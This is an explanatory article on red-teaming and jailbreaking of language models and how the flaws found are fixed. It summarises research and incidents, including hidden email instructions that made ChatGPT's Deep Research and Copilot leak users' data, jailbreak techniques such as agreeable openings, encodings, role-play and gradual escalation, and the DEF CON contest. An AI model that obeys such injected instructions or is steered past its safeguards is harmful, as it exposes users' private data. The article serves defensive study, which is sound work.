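# Red-teaming and jailbreaking of deployed AI systems, and how the flaws found are fixed

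## What red-teaming and jailbreaking are

Red-teaming means probing a system for failures so that its makers can fix them before they cause harm. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to testing language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Engineers who test self-driving cars do similar work, often under other names. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Both red-teamers and people with worse intentions jailbreak models.

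In 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point found that the sealed-off environments in which ChatGPT runs code for different users could reach the same internal service and pass messages to one another through it. In the demonstration described in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the victim's ChatGPT picked up an attacker's instructions from that service, read the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the contents back while answering an ordinary question. Check Point told OpenAI, which closed the path.

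### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red team back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the later term "red team". American commanders assigned some of their own people to play the enemy in exercises, and the team was called red because that enemy was the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The formal use goes back at least to the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

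The idea reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency sent independent evaluators to attack classified systems as an intruder would. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The reasoning was the same as in the war games. People who plan a defence overlook some of its weaknesses, so someone else should try to beat it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers might exploit AI, contains an early proposal to red-team AI systems. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year, and OpenAI invited outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out that November, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. The term became better known in 2023, when more than 2,000 volunteers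 attacked language models at the hacker conference DEF CON and, in October, President Biden signed an executive order that made red-teaming part of federal AI policy. Red-teaming has continued even though the order was later revoked.

### What counts as red-teaming, and what does not

The executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues object that this leaves nearly everything open, including which risks to look for, who should take part and what to do with the results. They compared six exercises by AI developers and at DEF CON. Some consisted of a single round, while others used early results to guide later rounds. Goals ranged from finding specific national-security risks to finding anything "harmful". They argue that offering such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every risk comes close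 to security theatre.

Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that developers test the model and neglect the system around it. They want red teams to question a product's design, its data and even whether anyone should build it. Including that last question stretches the meaning of "red-teaming" a long way, but the Check Point case supports their complaint about the neglected system. The flaw was in a service that delivered software packages, and a tester who only typed questions into the model would have had little chance of finding it.

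A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that results for different models are comparable. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, contains over 1,000 hostile prompts that experts wrote about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a similar but harmless one. A panel of language models grades the answers, and each tested model receives one score for how readily it produces harmful content and another for how often it refuses the harmless requests. A benchmark only tests for harms that somebody thought of beforehand. Microsoft's red team points out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that when a model gains a new ability, such as unusual persuasiveness, no existing set of questions covers the harm it might do, so someone has to explore. A red-teamer can also change the attack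 after every answer.

Red-teaming can also supply material for repeatable tests. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes turning the results of a red-teaming campaign into automated tests that the company can repeat on later models. Gray Swan (2026), a company that runs public attack contests with a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, builds benchmarks from the techniques found in those contests. The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's figures for instructions hidden in outside content ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, with up to 15 attacks allowed per case. A gap that wide is informative, but even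 the 2.3% was measured against a particular collection of attacks, and a real attacker can use others.

An audit compares a product or company with requirements set in advance and ends in a verdict. Red-teaming "is not an audit", a phrase Feffer and colleagues take from earlier work, and treating it as one may lead people to disclose less about weaknesses, presumably because they don't want to supply evidence that could fail them. Ordinary quality testing checks whether a product does its job when used as its makers expect, while a red team looks for ways the product could work against the people who rely on it. These distinctions are less clear in practice, and Gillespie and colleagues describe the relation of red-teaming to evaluation and to penetration testing (hired experts trying to break into a computer system) as still unsettled.

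### The layers of a deployed language model

People who use a chat assistant are dealing with a system built around a model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The developer does not want the model to share some of what it has learned, and therefore adds safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and follow its rules. This training changes how the model responds but does not reliably remove what it has learned, and it cannot cover every way of phrasing a request, as Kumari points out in *Explained*.

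Next, the developer building a product on the model writes instructions, usually hidden from the user, that set the assistant's role and limits. The model receives these instructions, the user's messages and any documents it has fetched as one long sequence. Markers separate the parts, but the model learns to treat the parts differently only through training, and it does so imperfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that language models often have trouble telling the system's instructions from the data they are supposed to work on.

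Classifiers are smaller automated systems around the model that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. They can miss harmful content and also block harmless requests, which are called false positives. A developer can choose to accept more false positives so that fewer dangerous requests get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this for its model Claude Fable 5, setting the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably innocent.

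Tools let a model act as well as write, by giving it access to email, files, a web browser or company databases. Its permissions limit the damage it can do. The same jailbreak that extracts an unpleasant paragraph from a plain chatbot may expose customer records if the model can reach them. The last layers are monitoring, which checks past use for patterns of abuse, and account rules, which determine who may use which functions and who loses access.

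Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop misuse. No single layer is perfect, so developers combine several that an attacker must get past. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth".

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a bookshop might set up its chat assistant never to give away the ending of a novel. A customer who gets it to reveal an ending, perhaps by presenting the question as part of a game, has jailbroken it.

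A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific forbidden behaviour. The customer's game, for example, might reveal who did it in one detective story but fail on every other book. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, so the same game would give away every ending in the shop. Real techniques fall anywhere between these, so testers have to choose a threshold. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, grades breadth from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a technique scores three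 if it works, without a redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A technique that worked in two such categories and little else would therefore get the Forum's top mark for breadth but not count as universal under FAR.AI's definition.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not trust. It is direct if the user types it. For example, our customer might make the assistant answer only in rhyme by typing an order that claims to come from the shop's manager. It is indirect if the text is in a web page, file or email that the model reads. Suppose a novelist hides an instruction on his website for any assistant that reads the page to recommend his book. A customer asks for a summary of this month's reviews, the assistant reads the page, and its summary ends by recommending the book.

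Direct injection can be used for jailbreaking, so the terms overlap there. With indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the person who asked for the summary may never learn why the answer came out as it did. The attacker doesn't have to break any rule about dangerous knowledge, because the assistant may already have permission to do everything in the injected instructions. In August 2026, Mascellino reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that a single crafted link could make Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant, send out company data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

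### Self-driving cars: failure without an attacker

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver. Its sensors and software play the role of the model in a chat assistant. Its makers design it only for stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. Chat assistants have no close equivalent to this limit. The car should handle whatever happens within those conditions, and it should detect when it is outside them and come to a safe stop.

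Such a car can fail without anyone tricking it. Someone could deface a road sign to mislead it, but more often the difficulty comes from ordinary road conditions. For example, the car may halt and block the street when temporary lane markings contradict the permanent ones. Engineers looking for failures therefore think more about traffic than about attackers. They stage difficult situations in simulation or on a closed track, and they study what happens on public roads.

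The contrast with language models is one of degree. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users who stumble into a failure as well as attackers who want one. The two kinds of system differ more sharply in how flaws are repaired. A company that finds a safety defect in its driving software has to file a formal notice with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. This notice, called a software recall, is required even when the remedy is an update that owners can get without visiting a garage. Language models have no equivalent procedure.

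### The six steps from finding to retest

Fixing a flaw in any system takes six steps: someone finds the flaw, reproduces it, ranks it, reports it, repairs it and retests the result. The order varies a little, since an outside researcher may report a flaw before anyone has ranked it.

The finder may be a red-teamer, an automated attacker, a user or, for a car, a bystander with a camera. The next step is to reproduce the flaw, which is harder than it sounds because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. A single try proves little, especially if it fails, so testers run the attack many times and count how often it works. With a car, engineers can rebuild the scene from recorded sensor data and rerun the software in it.

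Ranking determines which findings get attention first, and the Frontier Model Forum's framework is one attempt at a common scale for it. Findings are then reported to whoever can act on them. Outsiders usually write to the developer in private, because other people could use a published jailbreak. Developers later publish some findings in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that accompanies a model. There is no fixed standard for how much to reveal. The organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

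Developers can fix a flaw in any layer of the system. They may retrain the model on the attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training), add a classifier, rewrite the instructions or remove a permission. The people who find a flaw are often not the ones who fix it. At Microsoft, for example, the product teams are responsible for fixes.

Retesting means repeating the original attack, trying variations on it, and checking that the fix has not broken something else or increased the number of false positives. Developers do this themselves, and so do two government bodies that test models and their safeguards: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming is merely a performance unless findings are tracked through to a verified fix. Trying variations is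 the most important part of retesting. In 2025, researchers showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot leak data through image links. Microsoft closed that route by restricting where the browser could load images from, but the restriction applied only to the browser. In TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, the security firm Cato describes getting data out through other Microsoft services that still fetched outside links. Microsoft has since patched those routes too.

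## How human red-teamers test a language-model system

### Choosing the harm and the attacker

Before testing begins, the organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide which harm to look for and who might cause it, a step security engineers call threat modelling. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, summarise it as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers depend on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it was more concerned about misinformation and biased pictures.

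Microsoft's red team first identifies the harm a system could cause, then looks for ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this yields more useful findings than starting from a favourite attack. The team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow instructions hidden in it, so there is no need to test for that. A model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping someone write stories. In one exercise that simulated ordinary users instead of attackers, team members played people who had lost a relative or talked of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond.

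### Who tests, and what they can see

A developer's own staff know the most about a model, including its early test results and how the company built it, so at OpenAI they usually set the first priorities for testing. They may also be the only people who can test something the company must keep secret for legal or commercial reasons. But they have a conflict of interest, because they are judging their employer's product. Contracted outsiders reduce that conflict and bring knowledge the company lacks. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could draw up protocols for biological experiments.

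Outside testers can examine only what the developer gives them access to, and Ahmad and colleagues describe trade-offs at each stage of development and release. Testing an early version without safeguards can indicate what the model could do if every defence failed, but that version is awkward to use and the results may be out of date by release. Testers who get the model with its filters can attack those too, though the monitoring and account rules may still be missing. Only the released product has the full set of safeguards, but the public can already use it by then. Testers can send prompts in bulk through a programming interface (API), while the ordinary app is closer to what users will experience.

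Government institutes such as UK AISI also depend on developers for access to anything that isn't public. Independent researchers can usually test only the released product, unless the developer publishes the model itself. Entrants in a public contest see only what the organisers show them, which may not include how the safeguards are connected to the model.

Few outsiders can watch a company's red-teamers work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, partly because companies often test in confidential settings that an observer could not enter. Much of what is known about industry practice therefore comes from companies' own accounts, including those by Microsoft and OpenAI.

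### From a bad answer to a written finding

Some testers get a list of harms to look for and a set form for reporting them. Others decide for themselves what to look for, which suits a new kind of product whose risks nobody has yet identified. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as, or better than, the methods academic researchers have developed to calculate attacks from a model's internal workings. Those methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. One model that could read pictures usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when they were part of an image. In another operation, the team got private user data out of a product by combining several weaknesses, none of them enough on its own.

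After finding a failure, the tester has to find out how often it happens. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, they asked for office scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying either person's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Repetition gives a failure rate, but it does not explain why a prompt caused the failure or which other prompts would also cause it. An ordinary security hole is usually easier to explain and reproduce.

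Somebody must also decide whether the answer was harmful, and researchers often don't define harm clearly. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. A written definition helps only as far as the judge can check the facts. One member of the team labelled 1,040 answers by hand, and they noticed that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Microsoft's testers have had to call in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

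The written finding should let someone else repeat the failure and understand why it matters. OpenAI typically asks its testers for the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. Microsoft's scheme has five parts:

- the system under test
- the actor, meaning the person whom the testers are imitating, whether hostile or not
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, from the broad stages of the attack down to the steps that reproduce it
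- the weakness that made the attack possible
- the impact, meaning the damage that follows

Suppose a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox, and the summary ends with a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, the technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is the model's difficulty telling instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads, so it helps to record the impact separately from the weakness.

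The developer then has to decide whether the behaviour breaks any of its rules, though sometimes no rule covers it yet. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its set voice.

### A flaw in ordinary software

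By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In one operation, the testers played a hostile user of an AI application that processed video. They began by scanning the services the application relied on and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. A specially made file could cause the application's server to send requests to internal systems that the user had no right to reach, a weakness called server-side request forgery. An attacker could have used it to gain further privileges.

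The flaw was of a well-known type and was unrelated to the model's training. The people responsible for the application updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation should also limit the damage from future flaws in FFmpeg.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that red teams should look for old security problems as well as new ones specific to AI. Their case is persuasive, but we can't judge from their five case studies, which they chose themselves, how common each kind of flaw is. Because they could no longer test so many products by hand, they built PyRIT, a free toolkit that produces variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores the answers. Its scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. People still choose the targets, design attacks on whole systems and judge the answers that are harder to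 score.

### Anthropic's crowd of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to make an AI assistant behave badly. Most were hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, where they were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks this way and published them.

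The workers did not know which model they were talking to. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and each size had four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second had been shown 14 examples of good conduct. The third wrote 16 replies and returned only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to write replies that the scoring model rates highly.

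This last version became harder to attack as it grew, while the others showed no such trend. The version that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack at any size, though often because it was evasive. The examples of good conduct made little difference, which surprised the researchers because the examples had worked well on fixed test questions.

The result about size is less certain than it looks because it rests on the scoring model's ratings, the same ratings the reinforcement-trained version had learned to maximise. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. Microsoft's later experience gives another reason for caution. Its larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

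About 50 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few workers saved time by filling in the same template repeatedly. Reviewers who reread a sample of 1,000 conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, scoring 0.32 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Anthropic's own staff found in informal tests that asking the model to play a malevolent character could produce harmful answers, but the published collection didn't include this type of attack.

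Since then, developers have recruited more specialists, and testers have had to test models that can run code and use other software. Testers also increasingly use automated tools. With *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, a tester invents a character and an AI model rewrites the attack from that character's point of view. Its developers tried it with 11 industry practitioners.

### What counted as a flaw at DEF CON

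In August 2024, the organisers of the second generative red-team challenge at DEF CON asked participants for more than a bad answer from the model. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was protected by a separate classifier called WildGuard. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports.

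The contest's rules defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. These were set out in a model card, a public description of a model's purpose and performance, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that OLMo could not meet. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer therefore did not establish a flaw, because the card allowed for some. Participants had to show that OLMo failed more often than the card claimed, or that it was unsafe for a use the card seemed to allow.

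A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. The panel checked every report quickly, then read closely only those that passed. It returned most reports after the quick check, often because they gave only one example of a known kind of failure. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. Spot checks showed that some reports did not match their own data.

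Many of the hackers had come with single jailbreaks and did not see why these weren't enough. During the first day the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. They received so many $50 jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them by the evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges turned down his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks, but the $50 prizes he won in between kept him trying. After several talks with the judges he learned to build a proper case, and he won $2,350 in all. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

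The winner of the prize for best single submission later described the experience for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The winner also began with a jailbreak, then realised that the target should be the model card, which did not rule out legal advice. The winner asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, and it summarised them. The judges considered eight successful prompts too few and wanted 20 different ones. After the winner supplied them, the organisers changed the card to warn that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified person.

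McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make such harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because the warning did nothing to stop OLMo from inventing laws and can help only people who read it.

The judges also discovered a mistake in their set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system was supposed to refuse every time. Instead, it sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaking easier than the judges had expected. The participants had no way of knowing about the mistake. Their successes against the filter therefore reflect how the organisers had connected the two models as much as they reflect either model on its own.

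### How the wording of instructions shapes the results

DEF CON's organisers gave their hackers little direction, while organisers of other exercises have written pages of instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much the wording matters. They first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words and varied along 13 dimensions, such as how narrowly they specified a risk and whether they defined harm.

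The experiment used five real sets of instructions written for human testers, from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set to ask for one of three kinds of harm: to people's autonomy, to their bodies or to their minds. It did so at three levels of detail, from the broad area down to one particular harm, which made 45 versions. An attacking model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models that anyone can download. This gave 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 were usable, and another model judged whether each had succeeded.

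| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in medium detail | 16.1% |
| Harm named very specifically | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium-length text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the kind of harm. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to autonomy, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%. A specific request can focus the attacker, but it can also mention something the model has learned to refuse. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and more detailed ones only about 5%. Feffer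 and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but they did not vary length, examples and definitions independently. Whether a version had examples or a definition depended on which of the five original texts it came from, so the gap of seven percentage points for examples may be due to something else in those texts. The study also had no human participants, and a definition of harm that makes a language model more cautious might help a human tester think of something new. Finally, a success rate counts successful attacks without checking whether they differ, so ten versions of one flaw score higher than three different flaws.

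Still, instructions may have influenced the human testers in the 2022 exercise too. Anthropic asked its workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and did not mention programming. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get harmful code from the models, even though the models had been trained on code. The workers may have lacked the skill, but a report that counted only their findings would have made the models look safe in an area nobody had tested. Feffer and colleagues therefore want red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, along with their results. This is sensible advice even if the percentages differ for people.

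### What people do well, and what it costs

Human testers are good at noticing problems nobody told them to look for, such as a voice assistant that starts to sound like its user. They can also tell how an answer might come across to someone in distress or in another culture. Automated attackers produce many more attempts, but OpenAI noted in 2024 that they tended to repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that failed. Microsoft found that the English-only safety training of its Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. This may not hold for languages with much less text to learn from, and checking requires people who speak them. At DEF CON, the judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, so they restricted the second day to English.

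All this takes time and money, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford it on a large scale. It also gets harder as models improve, because testers need more expertise to judge the answers. The results can go out of date with the next version of the product. Testers learn about jailbreaks that could do damage if they leaked, and those with research or business interests get to see a model before their competitors do.

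The work can also be unpleasant, because testers have to think like people who want to do harm and then read the model's responses. OpenAI recommends fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support, and Microsoft wants its testers to be able to step away when they need to. But Anthropic, which warned its workers in advance and let them choose their own topics, found in surveys that most enjoyed the task. Automating the attacks can still expose people to disturbing material. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the output of their automated experiment.

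## The kinds of flaws found in language-model systems

The cause of a flaw largely determines how a developer can fix it. When Microsoft's testers found that a video application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, the application needed a software update, and retraining the model would not have helped. Most flaws in language-model systems come from gaps in safety training, the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, or training that rewarded the wrong behaviour. One incident can involve several of these causes, so the developer can choose where to intervene.

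### Gaps in safety training

Soon after ChatGPT came out, people began sharing jailbreaks on social media, and one website let visitors vote for their favourites. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why these jailbreaks worked on models that had gone through extensive safety training.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals can conflict. Suppose the customer in the bookshop tells the assistant to begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this one. But in its training text, a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic yes, so the model is likely to carry on and give away the ending.

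The other cause, mismatched generalisation, occurs when safety training does not cover everything a model can do. A model gets its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, while its safety training uses far fewer examples. It may therefore be able to read a harmful request in an unusual encoding or format without having learned to refuse it.

To test these ideas, Wei and his co-authors designed attacks around each cause and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, along with popular attacks from the internet. The main test used 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other half from the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written in 2022. Developers had used examples like these to improve their models, so the models should have been well prepared. The researchers labelled the answers by hand, and these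 are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding the request and the answer | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| The most elaborate combination | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

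Small changes to the attacks supported the explanation. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the instructions about refusals, it fell from 25% to zero. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests that both models had refused in plain form. At least one of the three attacks worked for 96% of the requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

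These figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much harm the answers could have done, because any answer on the forbidden topic counted as a success, accurate or not. The researchers also could not look inside either model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect.

Claude's results show the limits of a narrow fix. It resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, and it even refused a harmless request in the same form. But other kinds of attack still worked.

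Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. GPT-3.5 resisted encoded requests mainly because it could not read them, while GPT-4 could read them and often answered. As models gain abilities, safety training has more to cover. A larger model also has the same conflict between goals, because the conflict comes from what developers train it to do. They conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a request cannot recognise it as harmful.

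### What later research confirms and revises

Researchers still use the two causes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents new support for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis and calls the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

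An agreeable opening is so effective partly because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when its answers were made more likely to start like a refusal. The protection can therefore fail when an answer starts some other way. The same weakness makes it easier to undo safety training by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples). *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the request and reach an explicit decision before it answers, so that safety no longer depends on the first few words.

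Jailbroken models often still detect the harm in a request, judging by *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which measured signals inside models during attacks. Some jailbreaks suppressed the signal for refusal while the signal for harm remained. When attacks used persuasion, the internal signals sometimes marked the request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation between harm and refusal in two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It suggests that certain jailbreaks exploit this separation, but that is still a hypothesis.

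The harm signal can also persist while the model is writing. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's internal state at that point. The signs of harm became clearer as the answer went on. A developer could use such signals to stop an answer partway through, instead of teaching the model to refuse every wording. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals. These would presumably have more trouble with persuasive attacks that make a harmful request register as harmless.

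Some attacks don't clearly belong under either cause. Kumari's list includes conversations that move towards a forbidden topic in small steps, invented examples of an assistant complying, and crafted strings of characters. Microsoft found that its version of the gradual approach, called Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks interfere with several stages of a model's processing, so a single fix is unlikely to deal with all of them.

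Red-teamers, academics and hobbyists find many of these flaws, because anyone who can type into a chat window can look for them. The model's developer can extend the safety training or rely on classifiers, as Anthropic did after the bypass of Claude Fable 5. A company that has built its product on someone else's model can add filters and restrict what the model can access, but it usually has to wait for the developer to improve the training.

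### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. If the model has tools, an injection can cause it to take bad actions as well as give bad answers.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* describes a 2025 case involving Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that works through many sources to write a report and can be connected to a user's email. The security company Radware sent a test account an ordinary-looking email containing text that a human reader would not see. When the user asked for an analysis of the day's emails, the assistant read the hidden text, took personal data from another message and sent it to an outside server. Radware had written in the hidden text that the task was authorised and that the report would be incomplete without it. The attack ran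 on OpenAI's computers, so security software on the user's machine had nothing to detect.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August. The researchers say the core weakness is the assistant's ability to use tools, not the model itself. This is only partly right, since a model that reliably ignored instructions in emails would not have sent the data. But the distinction is useful when choosing a fix, because a developer can be certain that a tool is switched off, while training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions it should ignore.

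OpenAI used this approach for Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. The company launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Lockdown Mode switches off Deep Research, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the user's behalf. It also restricts web browsing to saved copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises an attack.

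OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of an attack, when data leaves the conversation. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer, according to the help page *Lockdown Mode*. Some risk of data theft also remains. For example, in workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write or change anything unless they are confident that an attacker could not see the result.

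Security companies find many of these flaws, often by building a complete attack against their own accounts. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which used indirect prompt injection and could expose a user's chat history and the facts ChatGPT had remembered about them. Developers can train models to rank instructions by source. They can also limit a model's tools and permissions or require a person to approve sensitive actions. I trust limits on tools more than training, but they remove some of the features people want an assistant for.

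### Bugs in the software around the model

Lockdown Mode itself had a flaw. When a user asks ChatGPT to write a web page, the application can show a working preview in the conversation. The page may contain malicious code, so OpenAI runs the preview in a sandbox, a closed-off area that cannot read the rest of the application and needs the user's consent to contact outside services.

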